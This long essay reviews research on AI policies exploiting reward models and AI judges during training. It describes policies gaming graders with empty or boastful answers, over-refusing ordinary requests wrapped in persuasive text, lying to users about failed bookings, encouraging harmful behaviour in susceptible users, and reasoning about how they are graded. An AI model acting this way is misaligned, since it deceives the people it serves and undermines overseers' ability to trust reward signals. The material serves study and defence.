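The judge in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed training run was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba that did well on ordinary tests. On 500 answers that the researchers graded by hand, its verdicts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 with theirs, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. But ordinary tests contain hardly any empty answers. Zhao and colleagues also gave a dozen judges ten empty answers to five sets of questions. Some were just a punctuation mark, and others were a phrase that introduces a solution without giving one. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted them 67 percent of the time.

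Other judges had different weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude 4 accepted under 1 percent of the empty answers on a set of general questions but 28 percent on competition mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 10 percent on the general questions and 4 percent on the competition problems. On another math set, a specialized grading model accepted one kind of empty answer on 67 percent of the problems and a very similar kind on 1 percent.

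A list like this shows a developer what a judge wrongly accepts, but not which of those errors a policy will find. In earlier experiments by Huang and colleagues, the policy never exploited a judge that often failed such tests, but did exploit a more accurate judge built from the same model. Lyu and colleagues tried to explain this difference.

### Exposure

A faulty pattern can earn reward only if the policy produces it and the judge then accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates. With 256 answers in each training step, the expected number of rewarded answers of one faulty kind is

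exposure per step = 256 × p × FPR

where p is the policy's propensity, the share of its answers that have the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. Both can be measured before training starts.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on a small policy (1.5 billion parameters) that answered math problems and whose only reward was the judge's verdict. They used 14 kinds of empty answer that other researchers had already described. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model fit any of the 14, so before training against a judge, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with empty ones. Each kind of empty answer made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. They rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so that a kind common in one version was rare in another, while the judge's false-positive rates stayed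 the same.

Lyu and colleagues did 36 main runs with seven judges, including three control runs without seeded patterns. Every ten steps, they had the policy answer test problems and measured, for each pattern, the share of answers that had the pattern, were wrong and still passed the judge. They counted a pattern as exploited once that share had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row.

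Six further runs had only two seeded patterns each, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. In one of them, the first pattern was a boast about the method behind the answer, and the second was a claim that a proof existed, without the proof. The judge accepted the boast on 61 percent of problems and the missing proof on 90 percent. But 2.13 percent of the policy's answers were boasts, and only 0.59 percent were missing proofs:

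- boast: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 rewarded answers per step
- missing proof: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4 rewarded answers per step

The policy exploited the boast, from step 60. A developer who had looked only at the judge would have worried about the missing proof.

The table shows how often each measure identified the first pattern the policy exploited. The last column covers four runs in which a rule blocked one pattern.

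| Measure | Main runs with exploitation (12) | Two-pattern runs (6) | Runs with a blocked pattern (4) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. These runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three versions of the policy. Each two-pattern run started from its own version, and Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions for those runs before training, so the two-pattern runs provide more evidence than their number suggests.

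The false-positive rate is still useful for finding which patterns are dangerous at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one 97 percent of the time, and the false-positive rate alone does so 94 percent of the time. Most of the 14 patterns were harmless because the judge in question rarely accepted them. Propensity matters most for predicting which of several dangerous patterns the model exploits first.

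Exposure also predicts when exploitation begins. The main runs fit the rule

first step of exploitation ≈ 280 / exposure

and the policy had typically collected a few hundred rewarded answers of the winning kind by then. For the original model, exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted every empty answer. The rule would then put exploitation at roughly step 10,000, far beyond the 300 steps of these runs and too far outside the data to rely on. Zhao and colleagues report a collapse without mentioning any seeding, so their policy presumably produced empty openings often enough by itself. Lyu and colleagues' results show that propensity matters, but not how high it is for a large model after normal fine-tuning.

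### A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit

Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against the two judges from Huang and colleagues' puzzle. One judge graded 97.9 percent of the policy's ordinary answers correctly, weighting right and wrong answers equally, and the other graded 93.3 percent correctly. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the less accurate judge in only one run.

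The more accurate judge accepted two of the patterns on 63 and 61 percent of problems, while the other judge accepted them on 13 and 37 percent. Fine-tuning had made the more accurate judge better at grading real attempts but worse at rejecting empty ones. A third judge, which was 98.5 percent accurate, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4 percent of problems, and the policy never exploited it. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to whether a policy can exploit that judge.

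### Why exploitation needed hard problems

In the main runs, the model in training exploited the judge's quirks only on hard problems, which the original model had solved in one or two of eight attempts. On easy problems, which the original model had solved five to seven times, the model in training did not learn to exploit even patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4.

GRPO gives an accepted answer more weight when the judge accepts few others in its group. Early in training, the judges that the policy could exploit accepted about 21 percent of answers to hard problems and 64 percent of answers to easy ones. At those rates, an accepted answer has an advantage of about 1.9 on a hard problem and 0.75 on an easy one, so a false acceptance moved the policy about 2.6 times as far on a hard problem.

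The pattern also has to do better than the answers it competes with. If the judge accepts a share q of all answers to a prompt, the pattern's advantage, averaged over acceptances and rejections, is

(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For the boast, an empty answer that the judge wrongly passes 61 percent of the time, this comes to about +0.98 on hard problems and −0.06 on easy ones. Honest answers to easy problems pass slightly more often, 64 percent of the time, so training on those problems gradually removes the boast.

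This is awkward for developers, who have good reason to train on hard problems because a policy learns little from those it already solves. Lyu and colleagues drew their easy and hard problems from different collections in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. Still, the arithmetic gives good reason to think it explains most of it.

### Blocking a pattern, and what comes after the first one

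Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that always rejected one pattern, which bears on the prediction that blocking one exploit shifts a policy to the next. In two of the runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, which the policy had not exploited, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited. The policy switched to a different one, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

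Exposure did not predict the replacement in one of those two runs. The pattern it predicted had a false-positive rate of 30 percent, but the judge was already accepting 26 percent of the policy's answers, so the pattern had almost no advantage and stayed rare.

Both runs support the prediction, since neither policy went back to honest answers. But there were only two runs, and Lyu and colleagues had seeded all 14 patterns, so a substitute was always available. Without seeding, the next pattern might be a hundred times rarer than the first, and the policy would then take much longer to start exploiting it after the first was blocked.

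A policy can also switch patterns when nothing blocks the first one. In three of the four two-pattern runs where the judge preferred the rarer pattern, that pattern took off 10 to 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by the end of training. Once boasts fill most of a group, the judge accepts about 61 percent of the group's answers, so one more boast has an average advantage of about zero. A missing proof, which the judge accepts 90 percent of the time, still has an average advantage of about +0.6. In every run with a later takeover, the judge accepted the new pattern more often than the old one. So exposure determines which quirk the policy exploits first, and the false-positive rate matters more later, provided the policy still produces the other pattern. In the run with the worked example, the missing proof had already disappeared from the policy's answers, and the boast stayed.

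### Quirks that come with good answers

Lyu and colleagues' patterns replace the answer. A judge may also overrate some feature of a real answer, such as confident wording, and then the policy can earn extra reward while still doing the task. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by building the quirk themselves. One AI judge scored each answer against a list of criteria. A second checked for a chosen feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it was present. Because they recorded the two scores separately, they could see whether a rising reward came from better answers or from the bonus.

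The experiments covered four features that earned a bonus (particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format) on two kinds of task, instruction following and health questions. The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. In those six, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell, which matches the prediction about tailoring. The policy trained on health questions with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, down from 42.8 before training. A policy trained without any bonus scored 47.4.

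Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478, and it tended to begin sooner when the feature was associated with good answers. In instruction following, the odds of an answer containing the favored words were slightly higher among good answers than among the rest (an odds ratio of 1.09), and exploitation began at step 116. The odds of self-praise were about half as high among good answers as among the rest (0.53), and exploitation began at step 478. Wang and colleagues suggest that training for quality spreads the feature at first, before the bonus has much effect. Six cases are too few to establish this, but it fits the idea of exposure, because the judge has more chances to reward a feature when it is more common.

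The policy's abilities also mattered. When Wang and colleagues asked the starting model for each feature, it produced the format 66 percent of the time and each of the others at least 95 percent of the time. The format spread most slowly once exploitation had begun. The researchers think the policy never exploited two of the combinations because their features were too rare in those tasks for it to find in time.

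### Choosing the best of several answers

A grader's quirks can affect a model's output without any training of the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. If a share p of the policy's answers have some feature, and the reward model always prefers them, the share of chosen answers with that feature is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, fine-tuned a model so that its good answers tended to mention "AI" and its poor ones did not. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word 79 percent of the time, but the reward model scored the one with the word higher 77 percent of the time. The rankings recorded which answer was better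 but not why, so the reward model learned to reward the word along with the quality.

In the main experiment, where the link between the word and quality depended on how the prompt was phrased, the share of chosen answers containing the word rose from 20 percent with one sample to 60 percent with 16. When the link held for all prompts, the share was 45, 65, 82, 94 and 97 percent with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 samples. The formula gives a maximum of 70 percent for two samples and 91 percent for four, so the selection was nearly as one-sided as it could be. Nine other biases, including sexism, brand promotion and a concern for self-preservation, also grew.

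Not all of this growth comes from a quirk in the reward model. Hahm and colleagues repeated the selection with four outside reward models that penalized the word, and its share still increased because the answers containing it were better. When they removed the link between the word and quality, the share stopped rising. A fairer test of the quirk alone comes from two ordinary models whose answers had no such link. When Hahm and colleagues trained them using reward models with the learned bias, the word's share rose from 10 to 21 percent in one and from 11 to 15 percent in the other. So the quirk does increase the word's share, but by much less than the headline figures suggest.

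Selection also can't exploit rare patterns often. If one answer in 9,000 is empty, as with Lyu and colleagues' original model, fewer than 0.2 percent of sets of 16 contain an empty answer. Training can make a rare pattern more common, because each empty answer the judge accepts makes the model more likely to produce another.

### Do models adapt to individual evaluators?

A patent attorney can look up an examiner before writing to them. A policy usually has no information about who will grade its answer, so training can fit it only to the average of its graders. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about paid annotators. Users are different because they reveal things about themselves in conversation.

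Williams and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users discussed a personal problem such as drug use with a chatbot. Most rated good advice highly, but a few rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the harmful behavior. Even when only 2 percent of users were like this, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged their behavior, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, it scored no differently from the original model. This fits the prediction that errors concentrate where nobody checks, although the users were simulated and the researchers had written the susceptible ones to be easy to tell apart.

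In another example from the same study, a booking assistant learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and learned instead to talk users out of making them.

Later models can adapt to an evaluator from a description, without training on that evaluator's ratings. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), language models chose which side of a question to argue before a judge. They changed sides significantly more often when the prompt described a judge who would disagree with their original choice. This adjustment is small, and it openly serves the assigned task, since the prompt told the models to convince the judge.

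Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for a less obvious kind in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

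| Saved version | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version followed the supposed grader's preferences over those of the company's leadership in both conditions. It already broke the promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents, so the new belief mainly made it more honest when it thought the grader valued honesty. A developer who tested only that condition would have found a fairly honest model.

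The documents may have influenced the model in a general way unrelated to graders, so Højmark and colleagues ran similar tests with harmless choices of coding style. During training, the model became more likely to follow the grader over users or leadership, while its choices between other authorities changed much less. Their companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), also tests the method on models they had trained to please users, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

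Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. It raised the grader's influence on the coding style of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, from 33 to 86 percentage points. A second model, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, changed far less.

These models acted on general beliefs about graders that the researchers had given them. To tailor an argument, an attorney must also find out what a particular examiner accepts. None of these experiments had a model learn the quirks of several AI judges and then recognize which one it was facing. Some models do look for clues about their graders, though. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that, as reinforcement learning went on, o3 and newer models had reasoned more about how they were being graded or monitored. METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*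 (2026) that the OpenAI agents that attacked the platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

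## Do habits learned from one judge carry over to new questions and other judges?

During training, a policy learns habits that its judge rewards. How much harm the judge's quirks cause afterward depends on whether the policy applies those habits to questions the judge never graded, and on whether another judge would catch them.

Yue and Vance used 814 training runs to study whether habits learned from a judge carry over to new questions. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short trivia questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0 and an abstention 0.5, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used 750 training questions and about 750 different test questions. The graders included an answer key, five open judges not much larger than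 the models being trained, and a much stronger judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The five smaller judges had no reference answer and output a probability that the policy's answer was correct. With the threshold for accepting an answer at 50 percent, the Qwen judge accepted 70 to 80 percent of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies trained against it learned to answer nearly every question. Yue and Vance therefore also used higher thresholds. At the strictest threshold, a judge accepted only about 35 percent of the untrained model's answers.

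### Verdicts on single answers

When a judge accepts a wrong answer during training, the policy learns to give that answer, but almost only to that question. The judge used to train a policy accepted the policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new questions. Comparing against other judges excludes mistakes that any judge would accept, so the difference reflects what the policy learned from its own judge.

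Training against an artificial grader gave the same result. The grader accepted a fixed 35 percent of wrong answers, picked by an arbitrary formula, so there was no pattern to learn. After the policy was trained, the grader accepted 83 to 85 percent of its wrong answers on training questions, but only 35 to 36 percent on new ones, about the rate expected by chance. The policy had seen each training question about five times and had memorized wrong answers that the grader accepted.

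More surprisingly, a grader's correct verdicts hardly carry over to new questions either. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a simple rule applied to the untrained model. The rule samples 32 answers to each question and abstains on the questions where those answers agree least, abstaining as often as the trained policy does. On a 100-point scale, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, which could be chance. Yue and Vance estimate that a grader's knowledge corrected about one new answer in a hundred. That makes sense, because a verdict on the capital of Yugoslavia doesn't help a model work out who directed a film.

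### Twelve verdicts and a lost category

A verdict can still affect new questions if they resemble the old ones in a way the policy can detect. Seventeen of the training questions asked for the capital of a state that no longer exists, and the policies could already answer twelve of them correctly. At its strictest setting, the Qwen judge rejected eleven of Llama's twelve correct answers. They fell below the threshold of about 98 percent, although the judge had not rated them as wrong. For example, it gave "Rome" for the Roman Republic a 96 percent chance of being correct.

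Before training, Llama could name 187 capitals of former states, none of which appeared in training. Afterward, it refused to name 98 percent of them, but only about 1 percent of present-day capitals.

To test whether the twelve verdicts caused this, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of its verdicts and changed only those twelve. When they used a list lenient enough to accept as many answers as the answer key, Llama refused 5 percent of the questions about former-state capitals if the list accepted all twelve answers, and 90 percent if it rejected them. The table shows the same experiment with a stricter list, copied from a Mistral judge.

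| Correct training answers rejected, out of 12 | Former-state capitals Llama refused | Former-state capitals Qwen refused |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is the average of only two runs, so the small drop in Qwen's last row means little. But four verdicts among 750 questions were enough to remove most of the category from Llama's answers.

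GRPO helps explain how such a small number of verdicts can matter. Suppose the policy answers "Belgrade" in seven of eight attempts and abstains in one. If the judge rejects "Belgrade", the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Unlike a memorized wrong answer, "I don't know" can be reused on any question, and the name of a state that no longer exists is an easy cue for when to say it.

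The policies also distinguished between former and present-day states more sharply than their judges did. The OLMo judge, for example, rejected 84 percent of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46 percent of those about present-day states. The policies trained with that judge refused 89 percent of questions about former states and 5 percent of those about present-day states. A developer who knew the judge's exact rejection rates would have expected the policies to refuse many more questions about present-day capitals.

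The policies could still name most of the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama correctly named 95 percent of the capitals it had been refusing to name, and Qwen 90 percent.

Several other experiments measured how much of a grader's effect on training questions also appeared on new ones:

| What the grader did | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---:|
| Accepted wrong answers picked by an arbitrary formula | 1% |
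| Accepted wrong answers that other judges accepted less often | 9% |
| Accepted wrong answers that all the judges accepted | 26% |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejected most correct answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

Habits carried over when they depended on something visible in the question or in the form of the answer. Mistakes shared by all the judges spread further than mistakes specific to one judge, largely because the shared mistakes more often concerned the form of the answer or the type of question.

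Llama's policies also refused 83 percent of the "In what country is X?" questions that the untrained model had answered correctly and almost unanimously. Policies trained with equally strict but random rejections refused 42 percent of them, so strictness alone explains about half of the refusals. These questions and the ones about former states are all short trivia. Yue and Vance looked for a similar effect in longer answers to harmless and harmful requests, but the judges' rejections there did not concentrate on any category, so there was none to test.

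### Why accuracy and abstention rates hide the loss

Llama could correctly name a former-state capital in only 11 of the 750 ordinary test questions. Refusing those 11 questions would lower its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and its average reward by 0.7 points out of 100. Three runs with the same grader and different random seeds ranged from 72.0 to 75.4, so a developer could not distinguish a loss of that size from random variation between runs.

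The abstention rate is even less helpful. In the experiment with the lenient list, the policies that refused 90 percent of former-state capitals abstained on 6 percent of all test questions, and those that refused 5 percent of those capitals abstained on 8 percent. Across all the strict judges, policies declined to answer 25.5 of every 100 new questions despite knowing the answer. For policies trained with random rejections, the figure was 26.6 at the same overall abstention rate, so the judges had changed where the policies abstained but barely changed the total.

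When the Qwen and Mistral judges accepted as many answers as the answer key, Llama earned almost the same true reward as with lenient judges and gave a third as many wrong answers, so a sensible developer could easily end up with this model. But Llama also refused to answer 42 percent of the questions about capitals of former states with the Qwen judge and 38 percent with the Mistral judge. Yue and Vance found these refusals only because they had noticed the judges' rejections in the training data and written 270 questions about former states.

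This partly supports the prediction that errors appear where nobody checks. The errors were concentrated in a category that the standard measurements don't separate from others. But the judge's verdicts caused that concentration, and no experiment compared categories that developers check with categories they ignore.

### Why a jury did not prevent it

Yue and Vance also trained policies with a jury of five judges from different developers, which accepted an answer if at least three members did. The jury was better than any member at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but it rejected eleven of Qwen's twelve correct training answers about former states and ten of Llama's. After training, Qwen refused 85 percent of the capitals it had known, and Llama refused 95 percent. When single judges of the same strictness were used, Qwen refused 53 to 82 percent and Llama 89 to 98 percent.

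Strictness is part of the reason. About 83 percent of Llama's answers were correct, so a jury that accepts only 35 percent of answers must reject at least 58 percent of the correct ones. The judges mostly rejected the same answers, whereas five judges with unrelated habits would have spread those rejections over many kinds of question. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three rejected it too 76 to 88 percent of the time.

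A less strict jury might do better. With a looser threshold, the same jury would have rejected two of Qwen's twelve answers and four of Llama's, while comparable single judges rejected four to eight. But Yue and Vance did not train a policy with the looser threshold, and in the strict experiment four rejections were enough to make Llama lose most of the category.

The result fits the prediction that shared quirks survive a jury, but it concerns correct answers that judges reject, while the prediction was about bad answers that they accept. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether judges accept bad answers, using grade-school math problems and judges that saw no reference answer. The jury had one judge each from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and an answer passed only if all three accepted it. During training, the share of the policy's wrong answers that passed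 rose from 41 to 73 percent, while its accuracy did not change. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge outside the jury also rose, from 56 to 85 percent.

Zhou made this easy to observe by having the policy answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy near 20 percent. When a similar policy trained on its own verdicts could reason first, about 84 percent of its answers were correct, and its acceptance rate exceeded its accuracy by only 9 points, compared with 74 points without reasoning. So the jury failed when the policy had many wrong answers to choose from, a situation that may not be typical.

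In Yue and Vance's experiments, a grader with no bias for or against particular kinds of question avoided most of the loss. It treated an answer as correct if at least 20 of the untrained model's 32 samples agreed on it, and rewarded abstention if there was no such agreement. Policies trained this way scored on average 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key, and refused 9 percent (Qwen) and 11 percent (Llama) of the questions about former-state capitals. The method did 3.4 points worse on one set of questions where Qwen's samples often agreed on a wrong answer.

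### How often do judges from different developers err together?

Kohli found that choosing judges from different developers makes their errors only slightly more independent. Errors of two judges from the same developer correlated at about 0.44, and those of judges from different developers at 0.39. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Panels of human annotators were worth roughly twice as many independent votes as the AI judges, though that estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

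Newer and more accurate judges seem to share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each picked the better answer 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Among the leading models in the study, the average correlation of errors was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

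The correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open one was only 0.07. It is low partly because their error rates differ. With rates of about 11 and 34 percent, the correlation could not exceed about 0.49 even if the small model repeated every mistake the leading one made. But 0.07 is far below that limit, so the small judges did err on mostly different questions. Adding five of them to six leading models roughly doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger jury was right 91.5 percent of the time, still less often than the three leading models from different companies, at 93.3 percent.

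*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models have more similar errors, but it found a substantially higher correlation between models from the same developer. The size of the developer effect therefore seems to depend on the models and tasks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that errors were correlated even between language models and a different kind of grader, called a decision model. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these may not be errors in the ordinary sense, since the human raters who set the standard may have followed unwritten conventions.

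### Learned outputs that win over other judges

All these correlations come from answers that no policy had optimized. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a policy trained with one judge also scores well with others. They used general requests that have no answer key, such as writing an essay. As the standard, they used gpt-oss-120b, a strong OpenAI model, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others were first trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and reasoned in writing before scoring. Liu and colleagues then trained policies with each judge and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' answers.

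Policies trained with judges that didn't reason eventually got near-maximum scores from those judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Training with a larger judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it. The policies had learned to exploit weaknesses in their training judges that gpt-oss-120b did not share.

Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored high with both. Their scores from gpt-oss-120b climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose quickly. But when Liu and colleagues read roughly 100 outputs from one of the best-scoring policies, they found that it was declining ordinary requests and surrounding each refusal with text meant to persuade a grader that refusing was correct. They rewrote the instructions for gpt-oss-120b several times to warn against such outputs, but it still gave them high scores.

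The same policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, was also tested on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark where OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. It scored about 90 percent on creative writing, just behind OpenAI's much stronger o3, but only 39 percent on difficult prompts, including technical ones. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 91 percent on creative writing and 86 percent on the difficult prompts. It had learned a related approach, which included writing passages that GPT-4.1 tended to mistake for part of the user's request.

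The policies did well with gpt-oss-120b partly because the reasoning judges had been trained to imitate it. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without showing them gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The smaller of these agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well as the same-sized judge that had seen the reasoning (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), but policies trained against it no longer did well with gpt-oss-120b. Imitating a model's reasoning may therefore copy weaknesses that agreement scores don't measure. GPT-4.1 wasn't used in the training, so its verdicts are better evidence of a quirk that judges share. But it comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b, and the policies that started from Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark.

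### One judge's quirks and common ones

In Zhou's experiments, a Qwen policy trained on its own verdicts, and the share of its wrong answers that it accepted as a judge rose by 26 percentage points. The share rose by 25 points for a larger Qwen judge, 15 for a Gemma judge and 9 for a Llama judge. Gemma's share had less room to rise because it started at 76 percent. The policy had learned errors that were most convincing to its own family of models but also worked on models from other developers.

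Errors that a better judge accepts may be more likely to carry over to other judges. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on math problems against Qwen judges of three sizes, then had a Llama judge grade the wrong answers that the Qwen judges had accepted. On Wang's scale, 0 means that the Llama judge accepted these answers as often as wrong answers from before training, and 1 means that it accepted all of them. Answers accepted by the smallest Qwen judge scored 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. Answers accepted by the larger judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36, although some of those for the largest judge were correct answers that Wang's software had misread.

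The larger judges' mistakes were often easy to understand. In one example, every step of a solution was right except the final sum, which was 31 instead of 41. Another judge that checks only for plausibility could easily miss the same error. If that is typical, better judges would have fewer quirks of their own, and a larger share of their remaining errors would be ones that other judges also make. The high correlations among leading models are consistent with this, but Wang's judges had at most 8 billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the test with leading models.

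Patent attorneys face a similar difference. A phrase that only one examiner likes stops helping if another examiner takes over the case, but a description that suits the whole art unit works with whoever is assigned. The difference determines how far a developer can trust a second judge's approval. In Liu and colleagues' study, scores from gpt-oss-120b revealed the policies that had exploited a quirk peculiar to their own judge. But gpt-oss-120b gave high scores to policies that had exploited a quirk it shared, and the researchers discovered this problem by reading the outputs.

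## Which remedies work for reward models and AI judges?

Scoring answers with a second judge is one of several defenses developers have tried. Most of them resemble something patent offices or courts have done.

### Several graders

At the European Patent Office, three examiners decide each application. Developers can likewise combine the scores of several reward models in an ensemble. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles in a simulation where a large "gold" reward model replaced human judgment. The researchers trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences, then trained a policy on the smaller models' scores. The gold model's scores showed when the policy had stopped improving and was only exploiting the smaller models, which happened less with ensembles.

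Ensembles of reward models did not eliminate reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues examined the remaining failures in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) summarizes their findings. Ensembles held up better when each member had its own pretraining than when all members came from one pretrained model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Even with separate pretraining, some faults appeared in every member.

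*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the errors of n reward models average out to zero, the bound on how much true reward the policy loses shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many models halves the bound. As with juries, adding models does not remove the errors they share.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, saw this happen with AI judges. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on grade-school math. The judge had no answer key. It read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". With the model as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 percent, nearly as fast as with an answer key. In a longer run, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled with phrases such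 as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four judges, adding models from three other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in the run, and the wrong answers followed templates that most of the judges accepted. All four judges were fairly small, so a jury of leading models might take longer to fail. But Yue and Vance's jury, which used a majority vote, and Zhou's, which used a unanimous vote, also failed, so averaging was not the cause.

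### Changing the judge during training

After the Waco order, plaintiffs could no longer predict which judge they would get, and filings there fell by at least half. A developer could also draw a different judge at random for each training step. Unlike a plaintiff, a policy cannot choose its judge or submit its answers elsewhere, so random draws would only reduce how often it is rewarded for exploiting each judge's quirks.

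A short calculation suggests that this would work about as well as a jury and no better. If judge j adds a bonus b_j to answers with some feature, the expected bonus under random draws from m judges is

(b_1 + b_2 + … + b_m) / m

which is also the bonus from averaging all m scores. Rotation is cheaper, since each answer needs one verdict instead of m, but a quirk that all the judges share pays as much as before.

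No published experiment seems to switch at random between whole judges during training. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training AI agents, draws the judge's grading prompt at random for each call so that a policy cannot fit one fixed wording. This shows that developers see a use for rotation but doesn't show that it works. The method in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) picks one reward model for each pair of answers by learning which is likely to be best. It outperformed both single reward models and ensembles, but this is evidence for choosing graders well rather than unpredictably.

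The closest experiment randomizes the grading criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check answers against a list of criteria and left out a random 30 or 50 percent of the list at each training step. All answers to the same prompt were graded on the same shortened list, so GRPO could still compare them. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy on separate benchmarks, and these scores were not used as rewards.

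On science questions, an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on the full list of criteria peaked near step 200. By step 600, its score from the stronger judge had fallen 21.5 points, to about 46 percent. With half the criteria dropped, the score fell 16.4 points, to about 53 percent. On medical questions, dropping half the criteria raised scores late in training by only 2 points on average, and it brought no gain for the smallest policy.

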